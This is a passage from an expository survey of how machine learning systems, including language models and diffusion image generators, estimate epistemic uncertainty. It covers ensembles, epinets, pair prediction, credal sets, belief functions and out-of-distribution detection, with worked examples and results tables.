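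On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, adding an epinet to a network hardly changed the quality of its single predictions. Its joint predictions about several labels at once were better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks, although the network and epinet together had fewer parameters than two members of that ensemble. An epinet doesn't represent a distribution over the large network's weights, so it isn't a Bayesian neural network in the usual sense. Osband and colleagues accept this because they proved that good joint predictions lead to good decisions.

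### Distance from the training data

Another approach bases uncertainty on how far an input lies from the training examples. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical model, assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, so its uncertainty is small near the data and grows with distance. SNGP applies this idea to neural networks by replacing the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. It also limits how much each earlier layer can amplify differences, so that distances between hidden states still reflect differences between inputs.

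This works well for an out-of-distribution input, such as a photograph of an animal that was not in the training set, but less well for missing facts. A question about an obscure person's birthday has almost the same form as thousands of questions in the training text, so it may lie close to them even though the text doesn't contain the date. A signal based on familiarity showed the same weakness when Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy's name and then named a paper that he did not write.

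### Whether one answer changes the next

An ignorant model should change its next answer after seeing one, as in the rabbit-or-duck example. Predictions about pairs of answers also show how far the candidates disagree. Take again two equally credible candidates that give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and suppose two people answer independently. The first candidate gives two yeses a probability of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and the second gives $0.1^2 = 0.01$, so the average is 0.41. A forecaster who knew the true probability of "yes" was 0.5 would give $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The difference of 0.16 equals the variance between the candidates' "yes" probabilities, since each lies 0.4 from their average of 0.5 and $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

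A single network can reveal epistemic uncertainty without containing explicit candidate models if it learns to predict pairs of answers. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a network on questions that each have two independent answers, for example from two human experts. The network predicts the first answer, then predicts the second given the first. They compare this to a student who peeks at someone else's answers. A student who already knows how experts answer gains nothing by peeking, so how much the first answer improves the second prediction measures the network's epistemic uncertainty.

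To check an answer $y$ of its own, the network treats $y$ as if an expert had given it and calculates how likely a second expert would be to repeat it:

$$C(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \text{ again} \mid y \text{ seen})}$$

If a network hasn't learned someone's birthday, it gives each date a probability of 1/365. Given an expert's answer, it should repeat that date with near certainty, so $C$ is about 1/365. If someone asks for a French city, the network might give "Lyon" a probability of 10%. One person's choice of Lyon isn't evidence about the next person's, so the probability stays at 10% and $C$ is 1. Semantic entropy is high in both cases, but $C$ distinguishes them.

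Johnson and colleagues prove that if the network is calibrated on pairs, the share of its answers that experts would never give is at most one minus the average of $C$. A system that answers only when $C$ is at least 0.95 would therefore hallucinate at most 5% of the time. The proof holds even if the prior is wrong, but it requires calibration over pairs of whole answers, which is hard to achieve for text.

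They tested this with a small language model trained on true statements about the digits of pi, such as "That's an even number". Early digits appeared in the training data more often than late ones. Filtering the model's statements by $C$ removed false ones at least as well as filtering by probability or by grouping answers by meaning. However, $C$ sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, usually for malformed sentences.

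A test on images measured how well several methods estimate their own epistemic uncertainty. More than 50 people had labelled each image, so the researchers knew the true share of people who chose each label. They could compare each method's estimate of the squared error in its probabilities with the actual error. Kang and colleagues describe this kind of error, the excess over that of a predictor that uses the true probabilities, as another definition of epistemic uncertainty. In a harder version, the researchers added extra classes and scrambled the centre of each image.

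| Method | Expected error | Actual error | Expected, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled in the harder version, while the disagreement among its members stayed the same. Pair prediction came much closer, even though all the methods trained on the same labels. But it needs two independent answers to each question, which ordinary web text seldom provides.

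*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Yadkori et al., 2024) proposes a method that doesn't require training the model on pairs. It puts a language model's earlier answers into the prompt and measures how strongly the model's next answer depends on them. However, a model may repeat text from its prompt for reasons other than uncertainty, such as a habit of agreeing with the user.

### Caution when any credible theory predicts harm

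Keeping rival hypotheses also matters for safety, because a system can then act on its worst credible hypothesis instead of the average. Suppose a system has three hypotheses about the effect of an action, with credibilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Under the first two, the chance of serious harm is 0.1%, and under the third it is 50%. A system that kept only the most credible hypothesis would estimate the risk at 0.1%, while the average over all three is about 5%. A more cautious rule would block any action with more than a 10% chance of serious harm under any hypothesis that has at least 5% credibility. That rule would block this action because of the third hypothesis.

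Yoshua Bengio and colleagues build on this idea in Scientist AI, a design they proposed in 2025. The system would have no goals of its own. It would generate theories to explain what it observes, and answer questions by weighing all the plausible ones. It could serve as a guardrail for another AI system, blocking any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system that keeps considering rival theories is less likely to be confidently wrong about a danger. Their proposal is a research plan and includes no tests of a working system.

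Johnson and colleagues demonstrate this in a small simulation where experts take short cuts across a frozen lake and always avoid one unsafe patch, which moves from episode to episode. A model trained to imitate them could see the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the model's samples included paths that might cross it. Seeing an expert take such a path would have shown that the path was safe and greatly raised the probability the model gave it, so $C$ was low. Filtering by $C$ rejected those paths and kept the safe way round.

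The rule needs a cut-off for credibility because, for almost any action, somebody can invent a theory on which it is disastrous. A low cut-off blocks useful actions, and a high one excludes unlikely theories that may be true. No cut-off helps if none of the theories includes the danger.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

A posterior assigns probability only to hypotheses that the prior allows. If the truth is not among them, more data make the system increasingly certain of whichever wrong hypothesis fits best, and the disagreement between hypotheses disappears. Johnson and colleagues produced this failure with data that varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. Given a large training set, an ensemble and a Gaussian process with an unsuitable prior both missed the rapid variation and reported little uncertainty about it.

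Choosing a sensible prior for a neural network is also hard. People may have reasonable expectations about birthdays or drug doses, but not about the value of one weight among millions. Researchers usually choose a bell curve and set its width for convenience or tune it for good results. In BLoB, changing this width trades accuracy against calibration. Training-Free Bayesianization sets the amount of noise by its effect on accuracy, which is a practical rule rather than an inference from the evidence. Advocates of credal sets object more fundamentally that no single prior can express ignorance.

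The approximations add their own errors. Laplace-LoRA approximates the posterior around one solution, BLoB treats the weights in $A$ as independent, and an ensemble may use three to ten points to represent a distribution over millions of dimensions. Osband and colleagues observe that methods that don't approximate a posterior can usually match the gains reported for Bayesian networks, as temperature scaling did for calibration.

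For hallucination, the most serious problem with the adapter methods is that they treat the pretrained weights as certain, although most of a language model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph note that ensemble members that start from the same weights are strongly correlated. If the pretrained model links a researcher to the wrong paper, ten adapters trained on commonsense questions will probably all repeat the mistake, and the ensemble will look confident in a wrong answer. Models that different teams built separately may share fewer errors, but they cost far more to train and run.

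Researchers have also done little testing of the adapter methods on free text. Nearly all the results for adapters come from multiple-choice questions, where the model can't invent an answer that isn't on the list. Wang, Shi and colleagues list the lack of free-text testing among BLoB's limitations, along with its need for repeated sampling and its restriction to fine-tuning.

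## The case for sets of probabilities

The Bayesian methods in the previous section need a prior, which their designers mostly choose for convenience. Some researchers see a more basic problem in using a single distribution to represent ignorance. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that a model should instead output a set of distributions, or assign belief to sets of answers as well as to single answers.

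### A deck of unknown composition

Their example is the chance of drawing the ace of spades, which is 1/52 for a complete standard deck. But an unchecked deck may lack some cards, contain duplicates, include jokers or combine several packs. Someone who still answers 1/52 for that deck is using the same number for two very different states of knowledge.

A credal set distinguishes the two decks. For the standard deck, it contains a single distribution, so the lower and upper probabilities of drawing the ace of spades are both 1/52. For the unchecked deck, it contains a distribution for every composition that the evidence allows. The ace of spades may be missing, or nearly every card may be one, so the lower probability is 0 and the upper probability is close to 1. Drawing cards and putting them back gradually narrows this range.

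How fast it narrows depends on which distributions the set contains. Suppose it contains one for every prior that carries as much weight as two draws. After $n$ draws, $k$ of them aces of spades, the lower and upper probabilities that the next card is an ace of spades are

$$\underline P = \frac{k}{n+2}, \qquad \overline P = \frac{k+2}{n+2}$$

Before any draws, these are 0 and 1. After 8 draws without the ace they are 0 and 0.2, and after 98 draws with two aces they are 0.02 and 0.04. The gap between them depends only on the number of draws, so it shows how much evidence there is.

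Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues also object to priors themselves. A Bayesian must choose a prior even without any data, and a bad choice can distort the results for a long time. Spreading the probability evenly is not neutral either. Suppose we know only that a square tile has sides of at most one metre. The chance that the sides are under half a metre is 50% if every length is equally likely, but 25% if every area is. (Their own example of this problem, Jeffreys' prior, is mistaken, because Harold Jeffreys designed it to avoid the problem.) Another objection is that probabilities must add up to one, so a single distribution has to divide the probability between two suspects even when the evidence shows only that one of them is guilty.

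### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can agree that one probability for one draw doesn't express ignorance, but deny that distributions in general have this problem. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual Bayesian alternative, a distribution over models and therefore over their predictions.

For the unchecked deck, a Bayesian might choose a prior for the probability of drawing the ace of spades, with an average of 1/52 and the weight of 52 draws. If the first card is the ace of spades and goes back into the deck, the probability of drawing it again rises to 2/53, almost double, whereas it stays at 1/52 for a deck known to be standard. A joint prediction about two draws therefore distinguishes the two states of knowledge, just as pair prediction does for experts' answers.

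A distribution over distributions can express more than a credal set can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts an example by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin about three tennis matches. In match A, the players are known to be equally good. In match B, nothing is known about either player. In match C, one player is known to be far better than the other, but which one is unknown. A forecaster might give the player who serves first a 50% chance of winning each match. A distribution over that chance has one peak at 50% for match A, is widely spread for match B, and has peaks near 0% and 100% for match C.

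A credal set easily separates match A from the others, but it may not separate B from C. The philosopher Isaac Levi, a leading advocate of credal sets, required them to be convex, meaning that they include every weighted average of their members. A convex set that contains 10% and 90% must also contain 50%, even though the evidence about match C rules out an even contest.

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues concede that hierarchical Bayesian models, which place priors over priors, can represent epistemic uncertainty and may solve some of the problems they raise. But they argue that such models need too much computation when there are many dimensions, and that Bayesian systems usually average their hypotheses into one prediction, which hides the disagreement between them. They want to generalise Bayesian methods rather than abandon them.

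Neither point shows that a distribution over distributions cannot express ignorance. Epinets and pair prediction avoid much of the computation, and a Bayesian system can report the disagreement among its hypotheses before averaging them. A better argument is that a distribution over distributions is more precise than the evidence justifies. Löhr and colleagues argue that a set only separates plausible models from implausible ones, whereas a distribution always adds further assumptions.

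### Evidence too weak for a number

Levi made the strongest case for this view. He argued that a person may be perfectly clear about the evidence and still refuse to state a probability, because "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Bayesians and Levi's allies both accept that real people don't have exact probabilities for everything. Bayesians blame limited computing power and self-knowledge. Levi and his allies think that even a reasoner without those limits should sometimes have imprecise probabilities, because the evidence is poor.

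Peter Walley, whose 1991 book made "imprecise probability" the common name for the field, likewise distinguished cases where a correct probability exists but we don't know it from cases where the probability itself is indeterminate.

The two representations can lead to different decisions. In Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. A distribution over the possible urns doesn't help, since for a single bet it averages to one probability per colour.

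A credal set can assign red a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue any probability from 0 to 2/3. Someone who compares the lowest probability of winning each bet will choose red over blue (1/3 against 0) and "not red" over "not blue" (2/3 against 1/3). Critics reply that people may make these choices because they suspect the bet is rigged. Some experiments also find these choices less common than researchers once thought.

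Credal sets also have awkward consequences. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and a reasoner knows nothing about some unrelated claim, so her probability for it ranges from 0 to 100%. A reliable friend then tells her that the coin shows heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Under each distribution in her set, the probability of heads now equals that of the claim, so her probability of heads goes from exactly 50% to anywhere between 0 and 100%. The opposite message, that the coin shows tails if the claim is true and heads if it is false, would have the same effect. She therefore knows in advance that either message will make her probability of heads less precise. Philosophers call this dilation. Seamus Bradley, a philosopher who favours sets of probabilities, defends them against the objection, but a Bayesian with one prior doesn't face it.

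A set can also be so wide that data can't narrow its range of probabilities. If it includes every possible prior for the deck, some will still put the ace's probability near 0 or near 1 after any number of draws. The rule of two draws excludes those priors, but the number two is also a choice.

Löhr and colleagues suggest a choice that is easier to interpret. They keep every model that makes the training data at least a fraction $\alpha$ as probable as the best model does. If a coin lands heads six times in ten, the best estimate of its chance of heads is 0.6. A fair coin makes that result 82% as probable as the best estimate does, so it belongs to the set for $\alpha = 0.8$ but not for $\alpha = 0.9$. The method needs no prior, but someone still has to choose $\alpha$, which determines how implausible a model must be to be left out.

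### Belief in sets of tokens

A belief function, developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, can express support for a group of answers without dividing that support among them. It distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of answers. The belief in a set is the mass of that set plus the mass of all the smaller sets inside it. Every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some credal set.

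*Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) applies this to a language model completing "Joe likes to play". An ordinary model might give "baseball" and "basketball" a probability of 0.5 each, either because Joe plays both or because the model has no information about which one he plays. In a belief function, a mass of 0.5 on each word means that both are equally good continuations, while a mass of 1 on the pair means that the answer is one of the two, with no evidence favouring either.

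The model still has to produce a single token. It divides the mass of each set equally among the set's members and adds up the shares. If $m(A)$ is the mass of a set $A$ and $|A|$ is its number of tokens, the probability used for choosing a token $t$ is

$$\text{BetP}(t) = \sum_{A \ni t} \frac{m(A)}{|A|}$$

Suppose the masses are 0.4 on "baseball", 0.2 on "chess", and 0.4 on the pair "baseball" and "basketball". The lower probability of "baseball" is 0.4, its own mass, and the upper probability is 0.8, because the pair's whole mass could belong to it. The probability of choosing "baseball" is $0.4 + 0.4/2 = 0.6$, which splits the pair's mass equally between its two members. The gap between the upper and lower probabilities, here 0.4, measures epistemic uncertainty.

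A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has $2^{32{,}000}$ subsets, too many for a model to handle. Mubashar and colleagues therefore sort the tokens into 8,000 clusters using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for tokens with similar uses. The model's last layer then has 40,000 outputs, one for each token and one for each cluster. During training, the target for an output is 1 if its set contains the actual next token and 0 if it doesn't. Extra penalties discourage negative masses and a total above 1.

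Mubashar and colleagues fine-tuned three models in this way and compared them with conventionally fine-tuned versions. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 89.6% for Llama2-7B, from 91.6% to 93.0% for Mistral-7B, and from 87.6% to 91.8% for Phi-2. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the answers became slightly more similar to the reference answers.

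The evidence about uncertainty is weaker. When Mubashar and colleagues replaced CoQA questions with ones from other passages, the average gap between upper and lower probabilities in the Llama model rose from 0.13 to 0.28. But the ordinary model's entropy also rose, from 0.39 to 0.90. The two increases were about the same size relative to how much each measure varied between questions. Replacing the answer choices in OpenBookQA raised the gap only from 0.00 to 0.02. The study doesn't compare the method with semantic entropy, ensembles or any other dedicated uncertainty method.

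The training targets are also a problem. With the loss function used here, the average loss is lowest when each output equals the probability that its set contains the next token. A model that doesn't know which sport Joe plays should therefore give 0.5 to each word and 1 to the pair, just like a model that knows he plays both. These outputs leave no mass on the pair itself. In practice some mass remains on clusters because the fit is imperfect, and it may be related to ignorance, but the loss function doesn't reward that relationship. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues say it is an open challenge to teach a model second-order uncertainty from ordinary data, such as questions that each come with one answer.

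### Uncertain attention

In *Credal Transformer*, Ji, Song and Huang (2025) represent uncertainty inside the network. They attribute hallucination partly to the way attention heads divide their weight among earlier tokens. A head normally converts each token's raw score $s$ to $e^s$ and divides it by the sum of these values for all the tokens. This keeps the proportions between the values but discards their overall size, so two tokens get weights of 90% and 10% whether their values are 90 and 10 or 0.9 and 0.1.

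The Credal Transformer treats these numbers as amounts of evidence and adds 1 to each. The results are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over all the ways of dividing the weight. For $L$ tokens with parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_L$, the weight of token $j$ and the head's uncertainty $U$ are

$$\hat a_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_k \alpha_k}, \qquad U = \frac{L}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

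With evidence of 90 and 10, the weights are about 89% and 11%, and the uncertainty is $2/102 \approx 0.02$. With evidence of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are about 63% and 37%, and the uncertainty is $2/3 \approx 0.67$.

Despite the name, this is a distribution over distributions, as in the Bayesian reply, not a set without weights. The network also uses only that distribution's average to compute attention.

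Researchers have barely tested the design. Ji and colleagues trained a small classifier on artificial sequences with a fixed pattern. Its average uncertainty was 0.04 on new sequences of the same kind, 0.14 on unfamiliar random ones and 0.20 on pure noise. The new attention made answering 4.4% slower and each training step 11.6% slower. They state that the Credal Transformer makes fewer confident errors on unanswerable questions, but give no figures for this. They acknowledge that its value for long texts and very large models remains to be shown.

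### Five adapters and a rule for answering

Existing types of network can provide a credal set. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) treats the predictions of Bayesian networks and ensembles as credal sets, and *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) does the same with an ensemble of five LoRA adapters on one language model. The adapters deliberately differ in size, learning rate, which parts of the model they change, and which random sample of the training data they use.

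Each of the five adapters gives every candidate answer a probability. The lowest of the five is the answer's lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability. The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers it can't rule out.

Suppose answer A has a probability range of 0.55–0.80 and answer B has a range of 0.10–0.35. The system returns only A, because 0.55 is above 0.35. A has the higher probability under every adapter and under every weighted average of the adapters. If the ranges are instead 0.40–0.80 and 0.15–0.50, the system returns both answers, because A's lower probability (0.40) is below B's upper probability (0.50).

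The rule is cautious because it uses only the ranges. If one adapter gives A and B probabilities of 0.40 and 0.15, and another gives them 0.52 and 0.45, both adapters rank A first. But A's lowest probability, 0.40, is below B's highest, 0.45, so the system returns both answers. Levi's own rule, which needs the full set of distributions, keeps only answers that are best under at least one of them, so it would keep only A.

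Free text requires more work, because adapters may give the same answer in different words. In one CoQA example, the question is what people make for the festival of Diwali, which the passage describes. The probability that the answer starts with the token "special" ranged from 0.03 to 0.94 across adapters, mainly because some gave more probability to the version with a capital S. The system could not select an answer from the first token alone.

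The system therefore writes out complete answers and records each adapter's probability for every one, dropping partial answers that can no longer compete. It groups two answers together only if all five adapters judge that they mean the same. In the Diwali example, all five answers it found formed one group, which included the correct "special holiday meals" and had a lower probability of 0.78. Each adapter also gave some probability, at most 0.22, to answers that the search never reached. The system adds this unexplored probability to the upper probability of every group, because the unexplored answers might belong to that group. It commits to an answer only if the best group's lower probability is at least as large as the highest unexplored probability. The example met this condition, and the system committed to a correct answer.

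### What the rule did in tests

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer on 73–91% of questions and got about 90–98% of those right. It committed on 31–48% of CoQA questions and 24–46% of trivia questions without a supporting text. Of these free-text answers, 91–96% were right, whereas 56–78% would have been right if the system had always given its best answer.

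The researchers then replaced the CoQA passages with ones that did not support the answers, and left the rule unchanged. The share of questions on which Gemma committed fell from 47.6% to 3.6%, Llama's from 40.4% to 3.6%, and Qwen's from 30.8% to 7.6%. Only a third of Gemma's remaining commitments were right, but there were just nine of them, out of 250 questions. Committing less often was the correct response, since the models' best answers were right only 12–14% of the time without the proper passage.

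The system was far too cautious on trivia questions with a supporting text. It committed to an answer on only 1–6% of them, although its best answers were right 76–86% of the time. The adapters formatted their answers differently, so too much probability lay on wordings that the search never reached. After the researchers replaced the texts, the system committed on fewer than 1% of the questions, although its best answers were still right 56–67% of the time, probably because the models remembered many answers from pretraining. A refusal to commit may therefore reflect disagreement about wording rather than ignorance.

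To find out how much of the benefit comes from the credal set, the researchers also averaged the same five adapters in the usual way. The table shows each method's percentage accuracy on the 80% of questions where it was most confident. The averaged adapters and the single model rank questions by entropy.

| Questions | Model | Single model | Adapters averaged | Credal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
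| CoQA | Gemma | 79.5 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| CoQA | Llama | 77.5 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| CoQA | Qwen | 74.0 | 74.3 | 82.5 |
| Trivia with text | Gemma | 71.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| Trivia with text | Llama | 89.5 | 94.0 | 92.0 |
| Trivia with text | Qwen | 73.5 | 90.5 | 86.0 |
| Trivia without text | Gemma | 73.5 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| Trivia without text | Llama | 78.5 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| Trivia without text | Qwen | 54.5 | 66.0 | 62.0 |

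The credal set did better than the average in five rows and worse in four. The difference between 0.845 and 0.850 for Gemma on CoQA is one question out of 200. The largest gain, for Qwen on CoQA, shrinks from about 8 points to 3.5 if the averaged adapters rank questions by mutual information instead of entropy. Both methods usually beat the single model by much more, but the single model was not fine-tuned on these question sets, so not all of that advantage comes from representing uncertainty.

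Credal sets did somewhat better than averaged adapters at detecting replaced passages with Gemma. On CoQA, the lower probability had an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.854 for the best score from the averaged adapters, and on trivia with a text the scores were 0.882 and 0.723. With Qwen, the averaged adapters scored higher. After comparing several ways of reading the same adapters, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin conclude that the ability to separate right passages from wrong ones comes mostly from the ensemble, and that the credal set contributes the decision rule.

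On free-text questions, the rule's decisions matched those of a simple threshold on at least 98.4% of prompts. The threshold was to commit whenever the lower probability is at least 50%. The rule therefore behaves as if the penalty for a wrong answer were fixed at 1 point, although they present not having to choose a threshold as an advantage. Users who face a higher penalty can raise the threshold on the lower probability. At a penalty of 4, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%, Llama answered 16% of the CoQA questions and got all of them right. At a penalty of 1, it answered 40% and got 95% of those right.

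The ranges also depend on how many adapters there are. For a fixed list of answers, an extra adapter can widen a range but never narrow it. On a separate set of CoQA questions, the share that Llama could settle from the first token alone fell from 39% with two adapters to 27% with five. Somebody has to choose the number and variety of adapters, just as a Bayesian has to choose a prior. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin think five adapters are too few to cover all the plausible ways of fine-tuning a model, and that the ranges are therefore too narrow. When they sorted the multiple-choice questions into 30 groups by confidence, accuracy fell within the average range in 24 groups and below it in the other six.

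The tests covered only short answers, and the method is slow, taking roughly 12 to 24 seconds per CoQA question compared with 2 to 3 for semantic entropy. All five adapters may also repeat the same pretraining error or rely on the same false document, as in other adapter ensembles, and the system would then commit to the wrong answer.

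## Uncertainty in models that generate images and molecules

Most of the tests described so far used questions with a right answer. A request for a picture of a dog has no single right answer, since many pictures would do and users usually want variety. An image generator's uncertainty is therefore about the whole distribution it has learned rather than a single fact. It covers which kinds of image exist, how common each kind is, and which combinations of pixels never occur. Where the training images don't settle these questions, the model may produce a dog with five legs or never produce a rare breed.

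Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to real images, and a network called the denoiser learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) instead consist of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into an image in a single step, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. Training pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator rates as real.

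### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

A model of the distribution of images can give out-of-distribution inputs a high probability, which makes low probability an unreliable test for them. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed this with Glow, a model that can compute the exact likelihood (probability density) of an image. After training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Glow gave photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection a higher likelihood than its training images.

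A more likely image takes fewer bits to encode. Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, needed 3.46 bits for each of the 3,072 numbers in a new CIFAR-10 image but only 2.39 for each number in an SVHN image, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of model also gave SVHN images higher likelihoods, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference.

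The cause is that the two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. For a single pixel value with the same average in both collections, the house numbers' advantage in average log-likelihood is approximately

$$\tfrac12\, c\,\big(\sigma^2_{\text{new}} - \sigma^2_{\text{train}}\big)$$

where $c$ is the curvature of the model's log-likelihood at the average and the $\sigma^2$ are the variances of the new and the training images. Near a peak the curvature is negative. The difference in variances is negative too, so the product is positive. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues show that the sign is the same whatever the parameters, which fits the failure of averaging. Reducing an image's contrast also raised its likelihood.

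Yet Glow doesn't generate house numbers. A biased coin shows how a model can almost never produce the outcomes it rates most probable. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about $10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads and 40 tails, so in practice nobody will ever see 100 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether likelihoods are typical of the training data, so a likelihood that is too high also counts as a warning. This test caught several of the difficult cases, but it can't catch unfamiliar images whose likelihood is typical.

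Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, add that simple images can occupy a very thin region of the space of all images. Suppose a model puts a millionth of its probability around a line and the rest around a flat sheet. If the region around the line is ten million times narrower in one direction than the region around the sheet, and otherwise the same size, its density is ten times higher, yet only one sample in a million lands there. This explains why the reversal arises when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images, but not when they are more complex. Their method accepts an image as familiar only if its likelihood is high and the model's density also extends in many directions around it. They also found the reversal in diffusion models.

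Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that likelihood would be the best possible detector of unfamiliar data if that data were spread evenly over all possible inputs. Real unfamiliar images aren't spread evenly, and a better model of the training data doesn't necessarily detect them better. In one experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a simple model got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images as it was made to fit familiar ones less well.

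Many detectors for diffusion models use reconstruction error instead. They add noise to an image, remove it with the denoiser, and compare the result with the original. This can fail too. Suppose familiar images lie at −1 and +1 on a line, and an unfamiliar one lies at 0. With enough noise, an image's original position can't be recovered, so the denoiser outputs the average of the familiar positions, which is 0. It then reconstructs the unfamiliar image almost perfectly and the familiar ones badly.

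Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove a more general version of this result. Their detector, DUO, adds a measure of how strongly features inside the denoiser react to small changes in the noisy image. In the example, a small change at 0 shifts the best guess noticeably towards −1 or +1, so the reaction is strong even though the reconstruction error is low. They compared detectors on twelve pairs of image collections. The AUROC scores below include an easy pair and a hard one, in which CIFAR-100 is a collection much like CIFAR-10 but with different subjects:

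| Method | Average of 12 pairs | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-100, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model's likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.480 |
| Typicality test | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.538 |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.462 |
| EigenScore, the best earlier method | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.642 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.657 |

The case from 2018 is therefore close to solved, but telling apart similar kinds of photograph remains difficult.

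### Regenerating an image from the same noise

These detectors judge images that someone gives to the model. To find faults in the images a model generates, Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, ask how much an image would change if the model's weights were slightly different:

1. The trained model turns some starting noise $z$ into an image.
2. A Laplace approximation, like the one for LoRA adapters, gives a bell-shaped distribution over the weights in the denoiser's last layer. The system draws five sets of weights from it.
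3. Each set of weights generates its own image from the same $z$.
4. CLIP, a separate network, converts all six images into lists of numbers, called features, that reflect their content.

If $v_k$ is the variance of feature $k$ across the six images and $\sigma$ is a small constant, the uncertainty is the entropy of a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the features:

$$u(z) = \tfrac12 \sum_k \log\big(2\pi e\,(v_k + \sigma^2)\big)$$

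Semantic entropy keeps the model fixed and varies the randomness. For images, that would mostly measure the variety that users want. Jazbec and colleagues instead keep the noise fixed and change only the weights, so they regard the resulting variation as mainly epistemic. Their method compares content instead of pixels for the same reason that semantic entropy groups answers by meaning.

They generated 12,000 images with each of two models trained on ImageNet, UViT and ADM, and discarded the 2,000 most uncertain images from each set. The main score, FID, measures how far the statistics of the remaining images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Precision is the percentage of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the percentage of real images that the generated ones cover.

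| How the 10,000 images were chosen | FID, UViT | Precision, UViT | Recall, UViT | FID, ADM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.46 | 60.9 | 73.8 | 11.31 |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.8 | 73.7 | 11.20 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 9.20 | 61.8 | 73.5 | 11.39 |
| Generative uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 10.14 |
| Realism score | 8.24 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 9.76 |
| Rarity score | 8.37 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 10.09 |

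BayesDiff also uses a Laplace approximation of the last layer, but it measures uncertainty in pixels and tends to flag images with cluttered backgrounds. The new method had the same fault when Jazbec and colleagues made it compare pixels, so comparing content rather than pixels matters a lot.

The realism and rarity scores measure how close an image's features are to those of real images and don't account for uncertainty about the model's weights. They did better than generative uncertainty on ADM and had higher precision on UViT. Generative uncertainty still seems to add information, because combining it with realism lowered the FID on UViT to 7.60. But all three filters reduce variety. The images with the lowest uncertainty look like textbook examples of their subject, so filtering by uncertainty may discard a good picture of something unusual.

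The method adds 250 runs of the denoiser per image to the usual 50. A version that adds 25 still reached an FID of 10.36 on ADM.

Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, object to treating only the last layer as uncertain. They split the variation in a single denoising step, from $x_t$ to the slightly cleaner $x_{t-1}$, into two parts:

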